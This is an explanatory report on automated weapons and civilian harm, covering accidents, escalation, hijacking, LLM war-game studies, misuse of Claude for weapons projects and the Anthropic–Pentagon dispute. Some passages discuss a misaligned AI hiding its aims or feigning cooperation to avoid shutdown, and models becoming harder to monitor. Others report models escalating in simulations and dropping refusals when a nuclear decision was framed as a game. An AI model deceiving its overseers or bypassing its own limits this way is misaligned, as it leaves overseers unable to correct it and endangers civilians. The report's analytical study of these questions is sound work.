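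Proving who was responsible would also become harder. The case against the pilots in Kherson depends heavily on their own videos, which show that they knew whom they were attacking. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone flies without a link, nobody can verify what it detected or targeted, even afterwards, and that a commander who chose only a category of target could escape blame. That is too strong as a general rule, because investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned a good deal from the drone's files. If they had found a drone set to attack any person in a residential district, the setting would be powerful evidence of what someone intended. But the investigators were lucky to recover readable files. If the Russians had encrypted the computer, or if every drone had exploded, they might have learned only that an unpiloted weapon had hit a building.

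A human pilot can also choose to spare someone. The pilots in the videos did not, and their units' channels celebrated the results. But the videos show only attacks, so they cannot establish that removing pilots would make no difference. When a pilot sees a woman with a shopping bag and turns away, there is nothing for a Telegram channel to post or for the Commission to count, so nobody knows how many people in Kherson are alive because a pilot did that. Software could also be made to leave people alone, and the engineering might even be fairly simple in an open street. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which relayed the New York Times investigation, developers can train such systems to recognise categories such as "river", "military truck" or "person". The same command whose pilots chased ambulances would decide whether the software treats a "person" as a target or as a reason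 to hold fire.

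## Errors, hijacking and loss of command

Even if a commander orders every drone to hold fire when it detects a person, the drones may still kill civilians because their software fails to recognise them as people. Every kind of weapon sometimes fails, but when a thousand machines run the same program, one flaw can affect all of them at once.

### Shared faults

Suppose an army launches 1,000 machines, and each has a 1% chance of a fault that makes it attack the wrong target. If the faults are independent, such as a cracked lens on one machine and a loose wire in another, about ten machines will fail. The number will usually be between 4 and 16, and the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million.

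Now suppose that the hardware is perfect but every machine runs the same software, and each operation has a 1% chance of triggering a flaw that makes all 1,000 machines fail. The average is still ten failures per operation, but no machine fails in 99 operations out of 100, and all of them fail in the other one.

An army could make the worst case less likely by dividing the machines among several programs that different teams wrote:

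| Source of the faults | Average failures | Chance that at least 100 machines fail | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults in each machine | 10 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Ten programs, each on 100 machines | 10 | 9.6% | Almost zero |
| One program on every machine | 10 | 1% | 1% |

If ten programs each control 100 machines, a large failure is more likely than if one program controls all 1,000, because any of the ten might go wrong, but it would probably involve only 100 machines. Dividing control limits failures in this way only if the programs are independent. If their developers trained them on the same images, they may all misread the same scene.

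Small risks also add up. If an army carries out 100 operations, each with a 1% chance of complete failure, the chance of at least one such failure is 63%. The chance that all 100 go well is still 37%, so a clean record is weak evidence that the software has no shared fault. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, relates this to Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Under this theory, accidents may be rare but are eventually inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another too quickly for people to step in.

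The harm depends on how much a weapon can do before someone stops it. Scharre compares weapons that attack radar transmitters, and asks what would happen if their software began to mistake civilian objects for radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so the crew can stop firing. The Harpy can spend more than two and a half hours searching for a radar, and its crew may be unable to recall any Harpies already in the air, though each can hit only one wrong target. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

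Scharre argues that human control protects against mass failure because people differ, so thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is generally true, but armies make people more alike by giving them the same displays, data and drills. In well-documented accidents with automated defences, whole crews have made the same mistake.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor, but the crew told their captain that it was an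 Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

The wrong identification probably began with a stray signal. Military aircraft answer electronic queries with a code, and an operator received one that the ship's crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had left his equipment querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Airlines shared the airport with the Iranian military, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

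The mistake about altitude is stranger, because the correct figure was on the crew's individual screens. The large displays that the captain and his senior officers relied on, however, could not show altitude. One crew member repeatedly called out, wrongly, that the aircraft was descending, and the captain's main adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the screen directly in front of him.

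Navy medical specialists suggested an explanation called "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. Several crew members later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of firing, but the airliner was at about 13,000 feet and passed through 7,800 feet only as it fell into the sea.

The captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire, in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the aircraft did not respond to warnings. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude report affected his decision. The head of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, doubted that it was decisive. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied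 only on information from the ship's system.

Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgement to people, so a fully automatic ship might also have shot down the airliner. The inquiry's verdict on blame should be treated with more caution than its recorded data, because the US military was judging its own officers. The inquiry found no negligence, and said that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. The Pentagon promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators but disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

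### The Patriot accidents

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crews believed it, whereas the crew of the Vincennes made their mistake even though their system was correct. No civilians died in the Patriot accidents, but the same kind of error could bring down an airliner.

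The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several safeguards failed together. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

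US Central Command instead blamed the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that another US military inquiry attributed the loss of the F/A-18 to operators at two batteries.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, which operated largely automatically. Automatic operation makes sense under heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot faced nine enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Its 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could cause deaths.

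US Patriot batteries fired on only 11 targets, and two of those, or 18%, were friendly. Two errors in millions of observations is an excellent rate, but the 18% figure is more useful for deciding how far to trust the system when it recommends firing.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the accidents to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Tests had already shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem and training did not warn crews about it. Because the army itself had taught crews this automation bias, Hawley cautions against blaming the operators too much. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, sees the same danger in drone swarms for disaster response, where whoever is nearest the system tends to be blamed unless an organisation assigns responsibility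 in advance.

Operators did at least limit the damage. As Scharre notes, they could stop firing once they realised something was wrong, whereas a Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down many more aircraft. But having people in charge does not prevent the first mistake, even after decades of warning. In December 2024 another US cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18, whose two crew members survived, and nearly hit a second. Navy investigators blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

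### Escalation at machine speed

All these systems were being used to shoot down targets that did not automatically shoot back. If both sides use automated weapons, one error may provoke another. Suppose two hostile states patrol a border with armed drones that automatically return fire. One drone mistakes a harmless movement for an attack and shoots. The other side's drones shoot back, and the software on each side treats the other's fire as confirmation of an attack. If the two sides exchanged fire every ten seconds, they would do so 22 times in the three minutes and 40 seconds that the captain of the Vincennes had to make one decision.

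Scharre's main evidence comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US share prices lost nearly 10% within minutes. US regulators concluded that a program had completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally take hours, and that high-speed trading programs had then driven prices down. Other researchers dispute parts of this explanation, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Most analyses agree, however, that automated trading made the crash worse.

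Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) warned that battlefields have no such fail-safe and that a "flash war" would be disastrous. An army that builds limits into its own weapons still can't switch off the enemy's. The comparison is imperfect, because traders' programs can sell almost instantly, while drones have to fly to their targets and eventually run out of ammunition. Losing a drone may also give a government less reason to retaliate than losing a crew. The danger for civilians is greatest if the first exchange leads to missile strikes or a wider war before leaders understand how it began.

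A person can sometimes catch an error before it leads to an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the false alarm. Petrov had only minutes to decide, and a system that responded in seconds would have left no time for such reasoning.

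Researchers have also tested how language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, behave in simulated crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier war game in which models played eight nations over 14 simulated days. Each game started with either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the models chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. All the models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The researchers found no predictable pattern in the models' decisions.

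*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a simpler game. Two invented countries compete for a resource, and in each round both choose a level of pressure from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch). Each model makes one decision, in the tenth round, and the researchers varied only the language of the prompt. The second half of the title, "Try Asking It in Japanese", suggests that changing the language can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear attack, even though the change has no military meaning.

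These results are a good reason not to let a language model decide on war, but they are poor forecasts of what would happen if someone did. In the nine-model game, only one country has nuclear weapons, and using them eliminates the opponent and ends the game, so a model that launches may be playing well because it faces no nuclear retaliation. Language models are also unreliable at choosing from multiple-choice lists, according to research cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), and both games require a similar choice. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found that the most capable models reason in sophisticated ways in simulated nuclear crises, but such reasoning can still lead to escalation.

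The models in both games play in turns, so the games do not test escalation at machine speed. They are more relevant to the slower danger that officials under pressure will accept bad advice from a model.

### Hijacked systems

A weapon that works perfectly can still kill the wrong people if an outsider breaks into its system or an insider misuses access the army gave them. The shared-fault problem applies in both cases, because a weakness in one machine probably exists in every identical machine. Scharre therefore advises armies to consider the damage that all weapons of one type could do together, not just the damage one could do.

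Hijacking could also enable mass killings by terrorists, who would struggle to build thousands of armed drones themselves but could take over a state's arsenal. Taking control of weapons and directing them at chosen victims is presumably much harder than disabling them, and a disabled drone is usually less dangerous. The case for this risk is mostly theoretical for now, and neither the Vincennes nor the Patriot deaths involved an intruder.

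Scharre points out that people have some natural resistance to takeover. Soldiers ordered to attack their own side may dismiss the order as a trick, but a conventional program can't consider whether an order makes sense. Some modern AI models can question or refuse instructions, which could restore part of that protection. But this ability would help little if an intruder could alter the model itself.

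The possibility of hijacking would also make it hard to tell who was behind an attack. The victims' government might retaliate against a state that never ordered it, and a state could order an attack and then blame hackers.

### Could a misaligned AI turn its weapons on people?

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The fear that such a system could use armed machines against people depends on four premises:

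1. Armed forces give an AI system command of many weapons.
2. The system has an unintended goal that testing has not revealed.
3. Attacking people would help it to achieve that goal.
4. People cannot stop it before it kills large numbers of them.

As far as is known, armies today use AI systems such as Maven to recommend targets, while people approve the attacks, so the first premise does not describe current practice. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, the American research organisation CNA argued in 2018 that common fears about military AI ignore the larger process around each use of force, and that the real risk to civilians from these fears is low. This is a strong objection to claims about the present but weaker as a prediction, because the bombing of the school in Minab showed that the process can miss an error when staff are few and commanders are in a hurry. Armies that want to react faster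 than their enemies also have a reason to remove steps from the process.

The war games show models behaving inconsistently, not pursuing hidden goals. A model whose advice depends on the language of the question may have no stable goal at all. It would still be dangerous in command, but through error rather than rebellion. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so users might not notice if a model did have a hidden goal.

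The third premise is the most speculative. People who find it plausible argue that almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can switch the system off, which gives the system a reason to act against anyone who might. But it could avoid being switched off without killing anyone, by hiding its aims or appearing cooperative, and many unintended goals would have nothing to do with people's survival. Even without hostility, an AI ordered to destroy an enemy force might follow the order too literally and give civilians too little weight. This seems more likely, since human commanders already do it.

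Maintenance crews could ground the machines, which would limit a long campaign but not necessarily the first attack. Drones that are already armed and charged could kill many people in the hours before their batteries ran out.

Evidence on whether models respect limits is mixed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* reports that several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. This doesn't prove that they would ignore a limit in a real war, since nobody dies in a game and a model may reasonably treat fiction differently. But a military system would need to distinguish reliably between an exercise and a war, and a refusal that depends on how people describe the situation is a weak safeguard. None of these studies gave a model control of actual weapons, so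 they can't establish how one would behave with that power. Governments can avoid depending on the answer by not giving models that control.

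## Civilian technology in weapons, and what its suppliers can withhold

Private companies, as well as governments, decide what an AI model can control, because the companies build the models. Private companies also make most of the parts in a cheap armed drone, including its battery, cameras and computer, and sell them mainly to hobbyists, farmers and factories. If these suppliers refused to sell to weapons makers, they could slow a weapons programme or keep it small. But they often don't know who the final customer is, and sometimes the customer is their own government.

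### What a weapons maker can buy or download

A group that wanted a guided weapon once needed its own specialists in flight control, navigation and image recognition. Now it can buy or download much of that work. A consumer drone keeps itself steady in the air, free autopilot software can fly a planned route, and free image-recognition software often comes trained to detect people and cars. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried a small consumer computer. General AI models can do much of the programming needed to combine these products.

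A group arming civilian drones also needs explosives, which drone shops and AI companies don't sell, as well as people and workshops to assemble the weapons and somewhere to test them. Consumer industry makes the parts cheap, but each drone still needs its own warhead. Civilian technology therefore helps a group build its first guided weapon more than it helps the group build an arsenal large enough for mass killing.

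### Six weapons projects that used Claude

Some of the most detailed evidence on how weapons makers use general AI models comes from Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including six cases involving conventional weapons.

| Project | How far it got | What remains unknown |
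|---|---|---|
| Yemen: a guided rocket and longer-range missiles | One test launch of the rocket, which apparently failed | Whether the group has since built a working weapon |
| Russia: a swarm of autonomous attack drones | Tests in simulation, and code loaded onto real circuit boards | Whether any drone flew, and who paid for the work |
| China: a system to intercept torpedoes | A specification, a proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the software | Who was behind it, and whether a manufacturer adopted it |
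| China: software for jamming radars and ranking air-defence targets | Twelve versions, with 12 targets in Taiwan as the default scenario | Whether any military unit uses it |
| Russia: buying restricted goods through other countries | Requests for quotes, tender documents and at least one order described as shipped | Which goods arrived, and whether all the customers were military |
| China: intelligence on microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings meant for senior officials | Whether the work led to any weapon or countermeasure |

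The Russian swarm is the most worrying of these projects for civilians. A small team, probably freelancers, started it in mid-May 2026. They designed drones that would coordinate with one another, select targets and detonate without anyone's approval, and one of the target categories was "person". The team trained image-recognition software on footage of the fighting in Ukraine to sort targets into "enemy" and "friendly". As Anthropic describes it, this scheme had no category for civilians, so it is hard to see how the drones could have told civilians from combatants, as the rule of distinction requires.

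The team said it had funding from Russia's defence ministry and two other Russian bodies, but Anthropic could not confirm this. Anthropic also does not report that any of the drones flew. The case is good evidence that people want to build such a swarm and can get some of the way with commercial tools, but it doesn't show that they can make one work.

The group in Yemen got further, using Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software. It was also working on a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. Within hours of the failed rocket test, the group returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic then banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

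In the four projects that developed weapons or targeting software, the users already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. These cases show AI helping established teams, which is less alarming than AI helping a beginner build a missile from nothing. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and it couldn't see what people did outside Claude. It also can't count the teams it missed or those that used another company's model. Even so, a supplier may discover a weapon while it is still being designed, whereas outside investigators usually have to wait until there is wreckage to examine.

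### How much the models can do

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published alongside the threat report, includes a test in which models had to work out, without searching the web, where 6,000 photographs were taken. The best model, Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 kilometres and placed 23.7% of the photographs within one kilometre. The top players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places, have a median error of 151 kilometres. The comparison is rough because the players saw different images and could look around the scene.

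The researchers also tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose maker has published its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run a copy. Kimi K3's median error was 385 kilometres, about twice that of Anthropic's Opus 5, but it placed 16.7% of the photographs within one kilometre, almost as many as Opus 5's 18.0%. Close guesses matter more than the median to someone hunting for a particular person, so the gap between the two models is smaller for that purpose.

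In other tests, the models wrote software for a simulated drone and improved it after each flight. The table compares Opus 5, the strongest model overall on these tasks, with Kimi K3.

| Simulated task | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured car | 80% | 15% |
| Hit a car driving at a steady speed | 47% | 1.6% |
| Drop objects within five metres of a stationary target | Nearly 100% | 83% |
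| Drop objects within five metres of a slowly moving target | 76% | 53% |
| The same with a weaving target and gusts of wind | 28% | Almost never |

In the tasks that involved hitting a car, the researchers had marked the car in advance, so these tasks tested last-stage guidance and not target selection. No model coped reliably with camouflaged or evasive cars, or completed the hardest test of navigation under GPS interference. These failures should reassure soldiers more than civilians, because civilians rarely have camouflage or decoys. The results therefore fit Choussat's argument about massacres with crude weapons.

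The simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, and nobody flew the software on a real drone. The tests also didn't measure how much a model would help a weapons team. Anthropic regards the results as a minimum because the models worked without the internet or a human partner. That is reasonable for the programming, but software that works in a simulator can still fail in the air. The group in Yemen used simulations too, and its rocket test still seems to have failed. Anthropic has a stake in how people read these results, since the same paper argues for protecting democracies' lead in AI chips.

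### Usage policies, bans and classifiers

An AI company can close the account of a customer who breaks its usage policy. Anthropic's general policy, for example, prohibits designing weapons. But by the time the company closes an account, the user has usually had some help, and the ban may not last. In one of the biological cases in its report, Anthropic banned a platform that resold access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. The operator later arranged for another company's more permissive model to answer requests that Claude would refuse.

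Misuse classifiers, programs that check what users ask for signs of misuse, can act earlier by blocking a request. After its investigations, Anthropic introduced new classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives. It expects them to be imperfect because weapons and civilian products need much of the same engineering. For example, software that follows a car for an attacker is similar to software that follows a cyclist for a film crew.

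The base-rate problem that affects target lists also affects classifiers. Suppose 100,000 people use a model to write software for drones and robots, and 50 of them are building weapons. A classifier that catches 90% of the weapons makers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 45 weapons makers and about 1,000 innocent engineers. But a wrong flag here delays someone's work rather than getting them killed, and the company has time to investigate every name.

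Companies can check their customers' identities and locations, but this is difficult online. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or Russia, yet five of the six weapons cases came from those two countries.

None of these measures works on an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. The maker can't see how people use their copies, ban anyone or take the model back. The Chinese team that built the air-defence software was already running a model on its own network alongside Claude. A company with a better closed model can still delay weapons makers by refusing to help them, but only until open-weight models catch up.

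### Export controls

Governments can punish companies that sell to prohibited customers, and they coordinate some of their export rules through two international arrangements. Neither arrangement is a treaty, and each member decides for itself whether to license a sale.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which dates from 1987 and has 35 members, aims to limit the spread of missiles and large drones. Its strictest rules cover complete systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of these systems. They have more discretion over systems with the same range but a smaller payload, and over many components. A drone that carries a 50-kilogram warhead for 1,000 kilometres therefore falls under the weaker rules. The drones that Russian pilots use in Kherson have too short a range to meet the regime's range limits.

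The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, has 42 members and covers a much wider range of conventional arms and dual-use goods. These include drones of any size designed for military use. They also include civilian drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least half an hour if they can also handle strong gusts. Many consumer drones fall below those limits. The arrangement generally exempts software that is freely available to the public, so it does little to restrict free autopilot software or published AI models.

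Neither China, which makes most of the world's small drones, nor Iran belongs to either group. Russia belongs to both, and it can block changes to the Wassenaar lists aimed at its own suppliers because members update those lists by consensus.

A government can also act alone. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. So a state can restrict a closed model quickly, but similar controls on an open-weight model would not stop anyone who already had a copy from using it.

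Resale is the main weakness in withholding physical goods. In Anthropic's Russian procurement case, the buyer wrote openly in briefings for a superior about avoiding European controls by sending goods through another country. Consumer drones are even harder to trace. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept getting its drones through resellers and volunteers.

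Export controls have some value even if they don't stop every sale. Buying through middlemen adds costs and delays, which matter more to someone who needs 10,000 computers than to someone who needs ten, and a very large order is easier to notice. Controls are therefore better at limiting how many machines an attacker can launch than at preventing anyone from building a single weapon. They don't restrain a country that makes its own drones or has a willing supplier.

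### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier's limits are most controversial when the customer is its own government. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

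In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He said he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

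Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted access to Claude for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. He said that the president and the American people, not unelected technology executives, would determine the future of the armed forces. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. The Pentagon also warned that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly argued for the America First Policy Institute that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

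On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

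Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March, under two laws. The label is normally for firms linked to foreign adversaries (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The military used Claude to support its operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and Lin found no reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department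 of War* (2026), upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

The results differed mainly because the laws are different. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the appeals court thought it was enough under the second law that Claude might fail when the military needed it, even without any bad motive. The majority cited Claude's past refusals of government users' requests and a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed a particular operation overseas. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

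The two courts also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's control over Claude. Lin found that the company can't see, change or switch off a model after delivering it to the Pentagon. The appeals court's majority stressed that Anthropic can build its restrictions into a model during training. Both points can be true, because Anthropic could not interrupt an operation but the next version of Claude might refuse something that the last one did. The Pentagon reduces that risk by testing each new version before using it. Unpredictability is also a weak reason for singling out one company, because the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models.

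Other companies seem to have accepted the Pentagon's terms. In January Hegseth had ordered every AI services contract to include an "any lawful use" clause, and he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use products from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. The companies have not published their full contracts, so it is unclear whether any kept limits beyond those in law. US policy permits autonomous weapons, subject to review, so a promise to obey the law would be weaker than Anthropic's limit.

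As of early December 2026, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal that ruling. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost. In support, 17 former national security officials argued that companies will not build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant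 the rehearing, but no decision is known yet.

The two sides now give different accounts of what they disagreed on. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Lin found that only two restrictions were still in dispute when the talks failed. Michael may have meant Anthropic's earlier terms or its policy for ordinary customers, which prohibits weapons design.

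### Should a company set such limits?

Companies often know best how their products fail. A lorry maker can state a maximum load without claiming a veto over army logistics, and Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons is largely a similar statement of its product's limits. Its objection to domestic surveillance is mainly moral, since Claude might be very good at that task. But companies, like people, can have moral reasons to refuse work. As machines replace soldiers who might have refused an order, the engineers and executives who supply those machines become some of the few people left who can refuse.

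The strongest reason for caution is that nobody elected these executives, who answer to shareholders and can change a policy whenever they like. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a value of almost $2 trillion, and the company told Lin's court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Investors may not always accept such losses for a principle. Another company could misuse the same freedom, for example by withholding software that checks target lists for schools and hospitals.

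If a supplier announces in advance that its model must never control an autonomous weapon, an army can plan to use something else, but it can't plan around a supplier that decides case by case in the middle of a war. Anthropic's two limits seem reasonable because they were clear and the Pentagon knew about them for years. Granting exceptions by telephone would not be reasonable, if Michael's account of that proposal is right. The Pentagon was equally entitled to reject the terms and buy from someone else, as Lin acknowledged. But it did not need to ban contractors from all other business with Anthropic to protect itself from an unreliable model, and the ban gave other suppliers a strong reason not to set limits of their own.

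Even a well-designed limit does little to protect civilians if other suppliers don't adopt it. The Pentagon lost access to one company's models for some purposes and soon had agreements with at least eight other companies. Anthropic's limits also didn't cover software that recommends targets for people to approve, which is how the school in Minab came under attack. Only governments can set limits that apply to every supplier and every army. Until governments agree on more, a contract that allows "any lawful use" protects civilians only as far as the laws of war do.

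## How the laws of war protect civilians from automated attack

The fullest written statement of those laws is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty better known as Additional Protocol I. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed, so the treaty did not bind the armies that picked targets in Gaza, Yemen and Iran. But its main rules on attacks are also customary law, which binds all states because states generally accept it as law. Customary law also has similar rules for civil wars such as Sudan's, which the treaty mostly doesn't cover.

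These rules apply whatever technology an army uses, and each requires someone to make a judgement. The table shows who could make each judgement when the weapon is autonomous.

| Rule | What someone has to judge | Who could judge it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons review (Article 36) | Would the law forbid this weapon in some or all circumstances? | People, before the army adopts it |
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) | Is this person or object a lawful target now? | People before launch, if the answer won't change; software, if a sensor can detect the relevant facts; otherwise a person at the time |
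| Proportionality (Article 51) | Would the expected civilian harm be excessive? | People before launch, if they can foresee every possible strike well enough; otherwise a person at the time |
| Precautions (Article 57) | What more could the attacker do to verify the target and spare civilians, and should the attack stop? | People before launch and, where feasible, during the attack; software can do some of the checking |
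| Martens clause (Article 1) | Where no specific rule applies, what do humanity and public conscience require? | Governments and courts, not the weapon or its operator |

### What each rule requires

Under Article 36, a state that develops or buys a weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use. The ICRC argues that reviewers can determine this only if they can understand and predict what the weapon will do. It also argues that they must review the weapon again if its software learns to select targets differently. But each state conducts its own reviews and doesn't have to publish the results, and soldiers can still use an approved weapon unlawfully.

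Distinction depends on facts that can change quickly. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature, which doesn't change from hour to hour, but a hotel meets it through use only while troops are staying there, and becomes a civilian object again when they leave.

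People are harder to classify. Article 51 protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he wants them for personal gain, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is helping the enemy. A camera would record the same movements in both cases. The law also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but states disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk.

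Software can apply the rule when its sensor detects the feature that makes a target lawful. The radar-hunting Harpy drone, for example, detects a hostile radar's signal, and its manufacturer says that it breaks off an attack if the signal stops. The legal scholar Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, contrasts this with weapons that recognise targets by camera. Their software learns visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so its accuracy is limited by how reliably a vehicle's appearance indicates what it is doing.

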